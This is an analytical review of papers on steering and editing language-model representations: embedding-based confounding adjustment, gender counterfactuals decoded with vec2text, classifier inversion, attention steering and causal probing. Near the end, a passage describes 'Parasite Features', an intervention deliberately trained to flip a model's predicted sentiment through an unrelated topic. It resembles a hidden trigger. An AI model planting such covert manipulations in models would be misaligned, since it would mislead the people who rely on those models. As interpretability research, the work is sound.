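A simple comparison of high-intensity and low-intensity texts includes the effects of every other difference between the two groups. The usual statistical adjustment is to compare texts that are otherwise alike, as measured by their embeddings. But a good embedding also records intensity, so a high-intensity and a low-intensity text never have the same embedding. Feldman and colleagues found that full embeddings predicted the intensity group almost perfectly, so texts from the two groups could not be matched.

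They respond by removing information about the intensity group from the embedding before using it for adjustment. One version predicts each coordinate from the group and subtracts the prediction. Another drops the first principal component, the direction in which the embeddings vary most, because it contains much of the information about the group.

Their theory says the remaining bias is at most 2Lδ, and the proof gives a tighter bound of Lδ. Here δ measures how much the other properties of the two groups still differ after the adjustment, and L measures how strongly the outcome responds to such differences. The bound is useful only if L or δ is small.

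In simulations with more than 600,000 generated texts, the true average effect was 5. For features that responded reasonably well to steering, the average error of the estimates depended on the adjustment and on the model that wrote the texts:

| Adjustment | Average size of the error |
|---|---|
| Full embedding | 3.9 to 4.3 |
| Group prediction subtracted from each coordinate | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| First principal component dropped | 1.0 to 1.2 |

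The improvement is large, but the simulation favours the method. Feldman and colleagues removed the group information from the embeddings before calculating the simulated outcomes from them. An unintended change that separated the groups on average, such as the council member's opposition to the ban, could therefore have little or no effect on the outcome.

It could with real readers. Suppose an insult lowers a reply's rating by 5 points, opposing the resident lowers it by 10, and high-intensity replies oppose the resident 60 percentage points more often. The groups then differ by 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 11 points. Subtracting each group's average from a coordinate that records opposition makes the two groups look equally opposed, so adjusting for that coordinate can't remove the extra 6 points. The insult then appears to lower the rating by 11 points instead of 5. To separate the two effects, a researcher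 would have to record each reply's position on the ban and compare insulting and polite replies that take the same side.

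## Changing gender in biographies and decoding the result

Gender in a short biography is easier to check than formality or tone, because a correct edit changes the pronouns, the title and perhaps the first name, and any other change, such as to the person's job, degrees or employer, stands out. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, made such edits by moving a biography's embedding and turning the result back into text. A string counterfactual is the text as it would read if the person's gender were different.

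They didn't follow the gradient of a learned score in small steps. They fitted a map between the embeddings of men's and women's biographies and applied it once:

s′ = enc⁻¹(f(enc(s)))

Here s is the biography, enc is the encoder GTR-base, f is the map, and enc⁻¹ is vec2text, which drafts a text and corrects it until its embedding is close to the target. The version of vec2text used here was trained for the paper on 64-token passages, first from a question-answering dataset and then from the biographies. The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 from the web. Each is labeled with a gender, male or female, and one of 28 professions.

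### Moving one group onto the other

The simplest map adds the difference between the two group averages. To turn a man's biography into a woman's, it computes

x_new = x + μ_F − μ_M

where μ_F and μ_M are the average embeddings of women's and men's biographies. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, proved that no other map of the form Wx + b gives both groups the same average with a smaller average squared change. Once the averages are equal, no linear classifier can tell the groups apart better than by always making the same guess. A nonlinear classifier may still manage it, and a decoder is nonlinear too.

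Avitan and colleagues tested three other maps. One of them, LEACE (Belrose and colleagues, 2023), erases gender instead of switching it. It moves both groups' embeddings until their averages match, again with the smallest possible change. An editor can apply it without knowing the person's gender.

MiMiC, which comes from Singh and colleagues, matches the spread of the target group as well as its average. For a single coordinate with standard deviations σ_F and σ_M, the map is

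x_new = μ_F + (σ_F/σ_M)(x − μ_M)

If men average 2 on a coordinate with a standard deviation of 1, and women average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, a man's value of 3 becomes 7, because both values lie one standard deviation above their group's average. With many coordinates, a matrix replaces the ratio of standard deviations so that the correlations between coordinates also match. If both groups follow Gaussian distributions, this is the optimal transport map, which turns one distribution into the other with the smallest average squared movement.

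MiMiC+ applies MiMiC and then adds twice the difference between the two groups' averages. On a scale where the men's average is 0 and the women's is 1, MiMiC moves the average man's biography to 1 and MiMiC+ moves it to 3. (The published formula has the opposite sign, which would move it to −1, but the results fit a move towards the target group.) A vector that far out may lie outside the decoder's training distribution.

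### Did the gender change?

Five paid raters judged whether the person in each text was male, female or unclear. The table shows the percentage of each answer before and after each edit.

| Edit | Male | Female | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMiC, female to male | 3 → 82 | 97 → 17 | 0 → 1 |
| MiMiC, male to female | 90 → 9 | 10 → 86 | 0 → 5 |
| MiMiC+, female to male | 12 → 84 | 87 → 16 | 1 → 0 |
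| MiMiC+, male to female | 91 → 9 | 9 → 88 | 0 → 3 |
| LEACE, originally female | 11 → 66 | 85 → 26 | 4 → 8 |
| LEACE, originally male | 92 → 64 | 5 → 32 | 3 → 4 |

MiMiC and MiMiC+ both changed the gender of most texts, with success rates of 82% to 88%. This is close to the best result the test allows, because raters agreed with the labels of unedited biographies only 85% to 97% of the time. Moving three times as far along the line between the averages raised the success rate by only two percentage points in each direction.

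LEACE rarely made the gender unclear. English biographies usually need a pronoun, so the decoder adds one, sometimes inconsistently. For example, one text begins "He has helped hundreds of people" and continues with "Diana helps people". But the gender in the edited text revealed almost nothing about the original, since raters judged 66% of the women's biographies and 64% of the men's to be about a man. LEACE therefore worked for hiding a person's gender but not for producing neutral wording.

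The edits also harmed the writing more than Avitan and colleagues conclude. After the female-to-male edit with MiMiC, raters preferred the grammar of the original 37 times and that of the edited text 6 times, and saw no difference 57 times. Avitan and colleagues report a p-value of 1.00 because their test counts every tie against the original. Without the ties, 37 of 43 judgements favour the original, which would happen less than once in a million times if the two were equally good. With ties excluded, raters clearly preferred the originals in both grammar and readability after all the LEACE and female-to-male edits. After the male-to-female edits, they were about evenly split on readability.

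### Changes beyond pronouns and names

As a control, Avitan and colleagues also decoded the embeddings without moving them. The decoder by itself paraphrases and sometimes alters numbers and places. It also makes the text more predictable. Perplexity under the language model Mistral 7B was 22.6 for the original biographies, 18.2 for the control texts and 18.3 after MiMiC. The move therefore hardly affects fluency, though these examples show that the fluent biographies can contain false statements.

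| Edit | Decoded without a move | Decoded after the move |
|---|---|---|
| MiMiC, male to female | Dr. Ahn, certified by the American Board of Pediatrics | Dr. Ahn, certified by the "American Academy of Nurse Practitioners in Pediatrics" |
| MiMiC+, male to female | A man in Arkansas with the credentials of an MD | A woman in Arkansas with the credentials of an RN (registered nurse) |
| MiMiC+, male to female | Dr. Russ Meka, formerly a research fellow in Norway | Ms. Meka, an assistant professor in New Jersey with an interest in social justice |
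| MiMiC, female to male | Naomi, a nurse with a master's degree in nursing | Still Naomi and "she", but with a master's degree in cardiology |

The last edit failed to change the gender but did change the degree.

Avitan and colleagues compared how often each word appeared in 14,560 biographies decoded with and without the edit. Pronouns, titles and first names changed most, as intended. Male-to-female edits with MiMiC also made "maternal", "newborn" and "domestic" more common and "hardware" and "enterprise" less common. Female-to-male edits made "developer" and "managers" more common and "caring" and "classrooms" less common.

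Single words in these lists are weak evidence. The ranking uses the ratio of the two frequencies, so a word that goes from 1 occurrence to 10 ranks above one that goes from 500 to 2,000, and the lists include "kau" and "1215242727". The interpretation is also flexible, since Avitan and colleagues treat "authority" as masculine but "leaders" as feminine for LEACE. The contrast between care and technology is more convincing because it appears with both MiMiC and MiMiC+.

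### Errors or evidence about the encoder

For an editor, turning a doctor into a nurse is an error. Avitan and colleagues mark some additions as stereotypical or otherwise undesired. For example, the original biography of Barry Wax, a Florida lawyer, doesn't mention family law, but after MiMiC+, "Ms. Barry" practises "all areas of family law", including child custody.

The same change is a useful finding for a researcher who wants to know what the embeddings contain. People often erase or switch gender in embeddings without seeing what else they alter, and decoding shows them. Avitan and colleagues conclude that language models encode subtle cues correlated with gender, beyond pronouns. Their word counts partly support this, because the comparison with decode-only texts removes the changes the decoder makes to any biography.

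But the map can produce such changes solely because of who is in the collection, even if the encoder associates nothing with gender. Suppose that nurses make up 20% of the women and 5% of the men in a collection, and that the encoder has a separate coordinate for nursing, with a value of 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else. The group averages then differ by 0.15 on that coordinate. The mean-difference map adds 0.15 to the coordinate for every man's biography, and MiMiC+ adds 0.45 on average, almost half the difference between a non-nurse and a nurse.

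Such maps are also meant to change whatever differs between the groups. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) applies optimal transport to the body measurements of 247 men and 260 women, and requires the men's mapped measurements to have the same distribution as the women's. For biographies, this would mean that the men's mapped biographies should include the same share of nurses as the women's. A map that kept every profession the same would fail this requirement, although an editor wants exactly such a map. Fitting the map separately within each profession would remove much of the conflict.

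The decoder may contribute too. Avitan and colleagues trained it on the same biographies, so once a draft contains "she", "RN" may become a more likely continuation than "MD". The decode-only control can't rule this out, because the decoder still receives the embedding of a man's biography there.

Side effects also occur without an embedding decoder. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) altered language models directly, for example by changing how the models represent gender. They worked out which random choices could have produced an original sentence, then generated it again with the same choices after the alteration, so that any difference came from the alteration and not from chance. Gender edits still changed unrelated completions, so vec2text can't be the only cause of such changes.

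The changed professions are good evidence of how men's and women's biographies differ in this collection, but weaker evidence of gender associations in the encoder.

Inaccurate biographies can still be useful as training data. Avitan and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions and measured how much its success rate differed between men and women. Adding biographies edited with MiMiC+ to the originals reduced the typical gap from 14.3 to 10.6 percentage points, while accuracy fell only from 86.4% to 85.8%. Deleting gender words from the originals instead reduced the gap to 11.2 points. A classifier trained only on decode-only texts was 81.5% accurate, which suggests that decoding alone lost some information about people's jobs.

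### MUtE and the problem with word overlap

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) tested whether a more flexible map gives better edits. It uses a reversible map for each group into a shared space, where both groups should have the same distribution. To turn a man's biography into a woman's, it applies the men's map and then the women's map in reverse. For a single coordinate, this preserves rank, so a value higher than 84% of the men's becomes one higher than 84% of the women's. MUtE repeats this matching for several rounds (four in the text experiment) and rotates the vectors between rounds so that it also matches combinations of coordinates.

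Saillenfest applied the maps to GTR embeddings of 628 biographies from Bias in Bios, all under 32 tokens, and decoded the results with vec2text. The reference texts were rule-based counterfactuals, which change only the gender words in the original. BLEU and ROUGE measure how much wording a decoded text shares with its reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. BERTScore also counts related words. The last column is the share of gender words in the output, such as "he", "her" and "Mrs", that fit the target gender.

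| Source of the decoded vector | BLEU | ROUGE-1 / 2 / L | BERTScore | Correct gender words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the true counterfactual | 78.68 | 0.92 / 0.80 / 0.88 | 0.98 | 98% |
| Mean difference | 61.00 | 0.84 / 0.64 / 0.78 | 0.97 | 46% |
| Linear optimal transport (the same formula as MiMiC) | 60.45 | 0.85 / 0.65 / 0.78 | 0.97 | 65% |
| MUtE | 32.93 | 0.67 / 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.93 | 85% |
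| Linear approximation of MUtE | 31.18 | 0.66 / 0.36 / 0.56 | 0.93 | 92% |

Among the four edits, the mean-difference map has the highest BLEU score but gets fewer than half of the gender words right. Saillenfest explains that the two simpler maps barely change the vector, so the decoder mostly reproduces the original. The original differs from the correct answer only in a few gender words, so an edit that does almost nothing scores well. The results do not include a BLEU score for the unchanged original, which would have shown how well a copy scores without any edit.

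A short invented example shows the effect. The original is "He received his degree from Ohio State and works as a doctor", and the correct answer is "She received her degree from Ohio State and works as a doctor." Three possible outputs get these scores:

| Output | Correct gender words | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He received his degree from Ohio State and works as a doctor." | 0 of 2 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 73 |
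| "A graduate of Ohio State, she is employed as a doctor." | 1 of 1 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0 |
| "She received her degree from Iowa State and works as a nurse." | 2 of 2 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 63 |

The first output is the unchanged original. It shares 10 of its 12 words and 8 of its 11 word pairs with the correct answer. The second is a good edit in different words, but it shares only six words and three pairs. Its BLEU score is zero because BLEU multiplies the fractions of one-, two-, three- and four-word runs that match, and no four-word run does. The third has the right gender but the wrong university and profession. It still has the same ROUGE scores as the unchanged original and a perfect score for gender words, so the two kinds of measure don't detect false facts even when combined.

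### What the true counterfactual adds

For the reference in the first row of the results, Saillenfest embedded the rule-based counterfactuals themselves and decoded those embeddings. This uses no map, and the target vector is correct by construction, so any remaining error comes from the decoder. That error lowers BLEU by about 21 points from a perfect match. The reference measures how well the decoder could produce the desired edit, while a decode-only control measures how well it reproduces the original.

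The decoder got 98% of the gender words right when given the correct vector, so the 46% for the mean-difference map is mainly due to the moved vector rather than a general inability of the decoder to switch pronouns.

Changing the gender doesn't require as much rewriting as MUtE does, since the reference texts have more correct gender words than MUtE's output and a BLEU score 46 points higher. This also weakens the case for MUtE, whose low overlap Saillenfest attributes to deep structural changes that preserve the core meaning. In one example, a man has a BA from Mercyhurst College in Pennsylvania and a PhD from the University of South Carolina. MUtE changes both pronouns correctly but moves Mercyhurst to South Carolina and places the PhD at "Eric University in Pennsylvania". Linear optimal transport keeps both schools but produces "He received her BA".

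The linear approximation does at least as well as MUtE on gender words, so MUtE's flexible shape probably doesn't explain its advantage. How far it moves the vectors may matter more. For Gaussian groups, optimal transport matches the target distribution with the least average movement. Longer moves could explain both the additional correct pronouns and the scrambled universities. Comparing the maps at equal distances would test this.

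The gap between the reference and each edit still has two possible causes. The moved vector may be far from the embedding of the true counterfactual, or it may be close but unlike any vector the decoder was trained on. Measuring the distance between the moved vector and that embedding would help distinguish these causes, since it requires no decoding.

The same reference could help explain why the doctor in Arkansas became a nurse. Avitan and colleagues could swap only the gender words in his biography, then embed and decode the new text. If the decoded text contained "MD", the map would be the likely cause of the change. If it contained "RN", the likely cause would be the encoder or the decoder, because this test doesn't use the map.

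## Optimising a control code against its own classifiers

The vectors in the biography experiments may have left the decoder's training distribution, but the published results don't include their distances from it. Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, measured such distances in a system that generates new reviews with requested labels instead of editing existing ones. They optimised a vector until the system's own classifiers gave it the requested labels, but the text generated from that vector matched those labels about as often as expected by chance.

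### A generator steered by 128 numbers

The main test uses Fyelp, a collection of restaurant reviews. A user asks for a sentiment (positive or negative), a gender (a label for writing style), one of five cuisines and a tense (past or present), which makes 40 combinations. The system represents each request as a control code z of 128 numbers, 32 for each attribute.

An encoder computes this code from a review. Four classifier heads read the attributes off the code, each from its own 32 numbers. An injector turns the code into a scale s and a shift b for the hidden vectors h of a pretrained language model, at every layer:

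h_new = (1 + s(z)) ⊙ h + b(z)

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. During training, the model learns to reproduce each review using its code, so the injector receives only codes of real reviews. After training, the user supplies labels but no review, so the code has to come from somewhere else.

The most direct source is classifier inversion, which searches for a code to which the heads assign the requested labels c:

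z* = argmin Σₐ CE(Wₐzₐ, cₐ)

Here Wₐ is the head for attribute a, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the head gives to the requested label. Since each head takes only its own 32 numbers as input, the sum splits into four separate problems. Bing and Shao solve each one with 50 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, starting from the row of the head's weights for the requested label.

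This objective has no natural stopping point. Suppose a head with two labels gives the requested label a raw output m higher than the other's. The cross-entropy is then log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is 0.127 for m = 2, 0.018 for m = 4 and 0.0003 for m = 8. The heads are linear, so doubling the code's 32 numbers doubles m. The loss keeps falling as the code moves away from the origin, and no term in the loss depends on where the codes of real reviews lie.

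### Correct labels from the heads, chance accuracy in the text

Bing and Shao graded the generated reviews with the benchmark's official RoBERTa classifiers, which were not used in the optimisation. Random guessing would average 42.5%, with 50% on each of three attributes and 20% on cuisine. The inverted codes reached 41.5% with LLaMA-3.2 1B, 43.0% with the smallest GPT-2, 45.3% with Qwen-2.5 1.5B and 46.9% with GPT-2 Medium. A request for a negative review of a bar produced little except the words "class", "kids" and "special", repeated many times. Other outputs were grammatical passages of city news or television coverage.

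As a second check, Claude Opus 4.7 judged the sentiment, cuisine and tense of 20 GPT-2 texts from each of three kinds of code. Texts from inverted codes matched an average of 0.80 attributes out of three, and none was a fluent review. Codes of real reviews with the right labels gave 1.90 matches and 16 fluent texts. Codes from a label-conditioned prior, a small network that predicts a code from the labels, gave 2.45 matches and 20 fluent texts. The 0.80 is below the 1.2 expected from guessing because the judge could mark an attribute as absent, whereas the RoBERTa classifiers have to pick a label even for gibberish. The sample of 60 texts is small, but the gap between inverted codes and the other two kinds is wide.

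More thorough optimisation didn't help. Bing and Shao tried step sizes from 0.01 to 1.0 and up to 1,000 steps, and accuracy stayed between 41.7% and 47.0%.

### Measuring the distance from real codes

Some coordinates of the code vary more than others, so a plain distance would be misleading. The Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation in standard deviations. Bing and Shao took the codes of 4,000 training reviews and computed a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each coordinate. Their values fit a version averaged over the n coordinates, which puts a typical review at about 1:

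d(z) = √[(1/n) Σᵢ ((zᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)²]

| Source of the code | Mahalanobis distance, GPT-2 | Mahalanobis distance, LLaMA | Distance to the ten nearest training codes, GPT-2 | The same, LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier inversion | 3.34 | 3.74 | 17.6 | 10.2 |
| A real review | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Label-conditioned prior | 0.50 | 0.60 | 3.2 | 1.7 |

This version of the distance ignores correlations between coordinates, so it can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values, such as a formal but short text in the earlier two-dimensional example. The distance to the nearest training codes doesn't have this weakness, and it ranks the three sources in the same order.

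A distance of 0.5 is itself unusual, since the codes of real reviews vary by only about 0.2 around 1.0. The prior predicts averages, and an average lies closer to the centre than most of the codes it combines. The injector evidently works with codes that are too close to the centre but not with those too far out.

Bing and Shao also measured how strongly the injector changes the hidden vectors, by dividing the length of the change by the length of the original vector. With LLaMA and an inverted code, this ratio rose from 3.3 at the first layer to 85 at the sixteenth, and on average it was 40 times the ratio for a real review's code. With GPT-2, it was only 2.7 times the ratio for a real review's code, although the inverted codes were about as far from the real ones and the accuracy was just as poor. The text can therefore collapse without a very large change to the hidden vectors. Bing and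 Shao do not explain why the two models differ.

The gradient steps may not be the only cause of the distance. At a step size of 0.01, 50 Adam steps can move a coordinate by only about 0.5, roughly one standard deviation of GPT-2's real codes, yet accuracy was still 42.5%. The starting point, a row of classifier weights, may therefore have been unusable before the first step. Generating text directly from that row would show whether it was. This matters for editing because an edit starts from the embedding of a real text rather than from classifier weights.

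### Distance penalties and the label-conditioned prior

If distance causes the failure, keeping the code close to the training data should fix it. Bing and Shao added a penalty to each attribute's loss, equal to a weight β times the average squared deviation, measured in standard deviations. Mueller and colleagues' 2017 likelihood constraint served a similar purpose by setting a hard boundary around the original sentence. Bing and Shao's penalty raised accuracy from 43.8% to 57.4% with GPT-2 and from 41.7% to 52.8% with LLaMA, and perplexity fell from about 130 to about 20. This is better evidence that distance causes the failure than the distances alone, because Bing and Shao changed the distance and the text improved.

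Too strong a penalty undid part of the gain. With GPT-2, accuracy peaked at β = 0.1 and fell to 48.7% at β = 3, presumably because a code near the centre of all reviews has few distinct attributes.

The pull towards the centre might help simply because any code near the average review gives readable text, and readable text does a little better with the grader. To test this, Bing and Shao tried a penalty that is zero within two standard deviations of the mean and grows beyond that. This penalty doesn't pull on codes inside that region, but it still added 8.5 points with GPT-2 and 9.0 with LLaMA.

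The label-conditioned prior skips the search. Bing and Shao froze the encoder and trained a small network to predict a review's code from its four labels, with squared error as the loss. Training takes under a minute. When several reviews have the same four labels, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of their codes. If one coordinate is 1, 2 and 6 in three such reviews, the best prediction is 3. The network therefore returns roughly the average code for each set of labels.

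| Source of the code | GPT-2 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion, no penalty | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Inversion, penalty towards the overall average | 57.4% | 52.8% |
| Inversion, penalty towards the average for each label | 60.7% | 52.7% |
| Random draw from a learned distribution of codes for the labels | 57.2% | 70.0% |
| Label-conditioned prior | 67.7% | 81.7% |

These figures are for combinations of labels that occurred in training, and those for the two penalties come from a subset of 312 reviews. The random draws did worse than the prior, although they came from a more flexible model. Bing and Shao explain that a single code carries the quirks of a single review, which averaging removes. In GPT-2 Medium, the standard deviation per coordinate is 0.43 among codes with the same labels, but only 0.33 among the averages for different combinations.

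They tested this by averaging the codes of real reviews with the same labels. With GPT-2, the code of one review gave 61.5%, the average of 64 gave 63.7%, and the average of 256 gave 68.1%, which matches the prior. The result for 256 supports the explanation, but the result for 64 doesn't fit it well, because averaging 64 independent codes already removes 98% of the variance yet brought only 2.1 of the 6.5 points. The figure for 256 comes from a single draw, so it needs repeating before anyone credits the whole advantage to averaging.

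The prior can also handle combinations that were absent from training, but it isn't the most accurate system of its size. With GPT-2 Medium, it reached 61.5% on one such combination, against 68.7% for Meta-CTRL, the best published system on that model. It also can't replace nudging for editing a comment, because it returns one code for each set of labels, and that code contains nothing about what a particular comment said.

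### Default predictions on degraded text

With LLaMA and the held-out combination, classifier inversion produced gibberish but still scored 64% with the grader over five runs. The text's average perplexity was 1,181, compared with 43 for text from codes of real reviews. Bing and Shao traced the high score to the grader's default predictions. On degraded text, the grader tends to predict "negative", "male", "present tense" and some cuisine other than American. The held-out combination was negative, male, present tense and American, so three of the four defaults were right. Accuracy was 100% for gender in every run and about 5% for cuisine.

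A constant prediction is right 1/k of the time if users request k labels equally often. If they request only one label, it is right either always or never. For this reason Bing and Shao take their main figures for inversion from the 39 combinations that occurred in training. They also ran a test with half of the 40 combinations held out, which they regard as free of the problem. Their numbers suggest otherwise:

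| Model | Inversion, half seen in training | Inversion, held-out half | Average of the two | Prior, held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40.1% | 48.5% | 44.3% | 55.9% |
| LLaMA | 34.5% | 50.8% | 42.6% | 69.5% |
| Qwen | 34.8% | 52.8% | 43.8% | 60.5% |

Inversion does better on the held-out half, which would be odd if the codes had any control over the text. The averages are close to 42.5%, as they would be if the grader's default labels were more common in that half. In that case, the prior's reported lead of 7 to 19 points on the held-out half is too small.

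In a simpler test with only positive and negative reviews and LLaMA-3 8B, two graders scored the inverted codes at 50.0% and 91.6%. Bing and Shao attribute the higher score to the grader defaulting to "positive", but a grader that always chose "positive" would get every negative request wrong, and this one got 83% of them right. Some sentiment must have survived in the words, even though the perplexity was 432. The grader that gave exactly 50.0% seems more likely to have had a default. So accuracy falls to chance for the four-attribute reviews, but a simple attribute like sentiment can survive in ungrammatical text, as it did in Mueller and colleagues' unconstrained beer reviews.

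The grader's default rating for garbled text could also affect the formality ratings of Wibisono and Wang's nudged comments. The target for every informal comment is "formal", so if the grader rates garbled text as formal, each decoder failure would count as a success. Most of their published sentences are readable, so a default is unlikely to explain the whole rise in formality. Rating a few hundred deliberately scrambled comments would easily show what the grader's default is.

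### What the failure says about gradient steering

Most working systems combine a classifier's gradient with a term for fluency, closeness to typical examples or staying within the training distribution. Bing and Shao removed such terms to see what the classifier contributes by itself, so their result is about one component and doesn't refute gradient steering. Their runs with a penalty did better than chance, and they leave open whether some penalty could match the prior.

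Adding a fluency term isn't sufficient either, because fluent text can also lack the requested attributes. PPLM, a 2020 method that combines a classifier's gradient with a fluency term, scored 42.5% on the same held-out combination in the published results that Bing and Shao quote.

### Steering attention queries

Two papers from May 2026 report more success with gradients, and both start from the activations of a real text. In the first, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, change a model's attention queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. Sparse autoencoders, like the one in Feldman and colleagues' experiments, turn the queries into a vector z in which few features are active. For each class k, such as "short path", cₖ is the average z of labelled examples. The score is the logarithm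 of a probability for the target class T:

p_T = exp(−‖z − c_T‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖z − cⱼ‖²)

This looks like a score with a built-in distance penalty, since it contains the distance to an average of real examples. The gradient shows that it isn't one:

∇ log p_T = −2(z − c_T) + 2 Σⱼ pⱼ(z − cⱼ) = 2(c_T − Σⱼ pⱼcⱼ)

The probabilities add up to 1, so z cancels out of the step's direction. The step runs parallel to the line from a weighted average of the class centres to the target centre, and it can move z past that centre. This is in effect a linear classifier with a cross-entropy loss, the same kind of objective that failed for Bing and Shao.

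Several differences may explain why it works better here. The search starts from the model's own answer and stops when the squared length of the gradient falls below 0.001, which normally means the target class has almost all the probability. Queries also limit the damage because they only change how much weight each token gets. An attention head still outputs an average of vectors that the model has already computed, whereas Bing and Shao's injector can scale and shift hidden vectors without limit.

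One of the tests has an exact grader. The model reads a map with walls and writes a path from start to goal, which should be short, safe (next to as few walls as possible) or long. A program checks whether the path is valid and whether it matches the best value found by a search algorithm. The table gives success rates for Qwen3-4B:

| Method | Short | Safe | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | 29.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
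| Adding a fixed vector to the hidden state | 53.9% | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| Replacing z with the target average | 47.1% | 11.9% | 7.5% |
| Gradient steps | 55.5% | 15.2% | 8.4% |
| Gradient steps with a penalty for leaving the starting point | 56.0% | 14.5% | 7.4% |

The gradient steps helped most with requests for safe paths. They still failed on about 85% of those requests, even though the search runs until the score has almost stopped rising. About a fifth of Qwen's steered paths broke the rules, for instance by crossing a wall. With the model Phi-3, more than half of the steered paths broke them, compared with 36% to 39% for the fixed vector.

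Replacing z with an average did worse than gradient steps here, but it was the best choice for Bing and Shao. The tasks differ in what the vector has to preserve. A new review needs only its four attributes, but a query also depends on the particular map, and averaging over many maps loses that information. Editing a comment is more like the query task.

In another test, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas steered feedback on C++ exercises towards six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of thinking skills from "remember" to "create". GPT-4o judged that 25.4% of the outputs had the intended level, and Claude judged that 27.1% did. Guessing, or always writing at the same level, would score 16.7%. Here the penalty for leaving the starting point lowered the averages to 18.3% and 18.9%, because most of the feedback stayed at "evaluate", the model's usual level. Bing and Shao's penalty measures distance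 from the centre of all real codes, so it allows a move from one kind of real text to another, while a penalty on distance from the start discourages every edit.

The judges rated the feedback's level and whether it engaged with the code, but not whether it was correct. In one published example counted as a success, feedback steered towards "analyze" describes a student's program as working correctly, but the program doesn't compile.

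### Raising one word's margin over another

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own outputs as the score instead of training a separate one. To change "is" to "are" after "The key", the method raises the model's raw output for "are" minus its raw output for "is". At the last layer, the gradient of this score is w_are − w_is, the difference between the two words' rows in the output matrix. The model computes its next-word probabilities from the same hidden vector, so raising the score always makes "are" more likely relative to "is", and a large enough step along the gradient makes "are" the more likely of the two.

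They grade their edits with separate probes rather than decoded text, training the probes on unaltered hidden vectors and applying them to the altered ones. Completeness is the probability that a probe gives to the new value, such as a plural subject. Selectivity measures how little a second probe's output changes for an unrelated property, such as the number of another noun. On Wikipedia sentences with Llama-3-8B, completeness was 0.94 and selectivity 0.81. Raising the new word without lowering the old one cut completeness to 0.74. Because the probes were trained only on unaltered vectors, a high value could be as misleading as the confidence of Bing and Shao's heads.

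For edits to longer texts, Khorasani and colleagues extend the gradient several words ahead, so that earlier words can adapt to a later change. They give examples but no success rates. Changing "was" to "were" turned "Today, he was upset and left the room" into "Today, we were upset and left the room". They present this as a success because the grammar is right, though the sentence is now about different people. In a sentence about a boy who took his own bag, changing "his" to "her" left "the boy" in place, and the model began the next sentence with "She". They count this as a failure and attribute it to the gradient being too weak to reach the subject several words earlier. Both outputs contain the requested word, so a check for that word alone would have passed them.

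## Steering sentiment through topic, and other side effects

An edit can change the intended property indirectly, through a different one. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained an intervention that works this way. It changes whether a language model expects a sentence to be positive or negative, but it depends on whether the sentence is about entertainment or food.

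### Changing predicted sentiment through the subject

In the experiment, Llama 3.1 8B reads text such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding. Overall, the sentiment is" and predicts the next word. Sutter and colleagues compare the probabilities it assigns to "positive" and "negative". Each sentence's subject is an entertainment noun or a food noun, and its two adjectives are both positive or both negative. A competent model should judge the sentiment by the adjectives and ignore the subject.

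Each intervention uses two sentences, a base and a source. A learned linear map converts the model's hidden vector for each into new coordinates. The intervention replaces one of the base's coordinates with the source's and then reverses the map. Sutter and colleagues trained the map to tie entertainment to "positive" and food to "negative". If the base is the concert sentence and the source is "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", the intervention should make "negative" more probable, even though both sentences are positive.

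Sutter and colleagues trained on 600 pairs and tested on 400 others with different nouns and adjectives. When the two subjects came from different categories, the log-odds of the target label rose by 3.6 on average, which multiplies its probability relative to the other label by about 37. The prediction may not have flipped every time. If "positive" starts out 100 times as probable as "negative", it is still 2.7 times as probable after this change. The model does lean towards "positive", and they don't report how often the more probable label changed.

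When both subjects came from the same category, the average size of the change was 1.5, a factor of about 4.4. This average disregards direction, so changes of +1.5 and −1.5 would average 1.5 rather than 0, whereas changes in the wrong direction lower the 3.6 average. Sutter and colleagues say these interventions are not neutral, because the training also rewarded them for raising the label tied to the shared category. The difference in topic therefore seems to produce most of the effect, but its exact share can't be calculated from the two averages.

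### The geometric condition in two dimensions

Sutter and colleagues also prove a theorem about when such a map exists. As a sketch, suppose the hidden vector has only two coordinates. The horizontal coordinate separates the topics, with entertainment sentences between 0.9 and 1.1 and food sentences between −1.1 and −0.9. The vertical coordinate controls the prediction, which is "positive" above 1 and "negative" below −1. Sentences with positive adjectives have a vertical coordinate of 2 and those with negative adjectives have −2, whatever their topic. In this model, topic does not affect the predicted sentiment.

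The intervention has this form:

h_new = h_base + ⟨r, h_source − h_base⟩ w

The angle brackets give the difference between the two sentences along r, and the base moves in the direction w. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, λ), the intervention measures the difference in topic and adds λ times that difference to the height. If λ is 2, the concert sentence is at (1, 2) and the breakfast sentence is at (−1, 2). The topic difference is −2, so the concert sentence moves to (−1, −2) and the model now predicts "negative". Two entertainment sentences differ by at most 0.2 in topic, so an intervention between them changes the height by at most 0.4 and does not change the prediction.

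This works if λ is large enough for every change of topic to reach the opposite region, but small enough that differences within a topic don't cross a threshold:

3 / 1.8 < λ < 1 / 0.2

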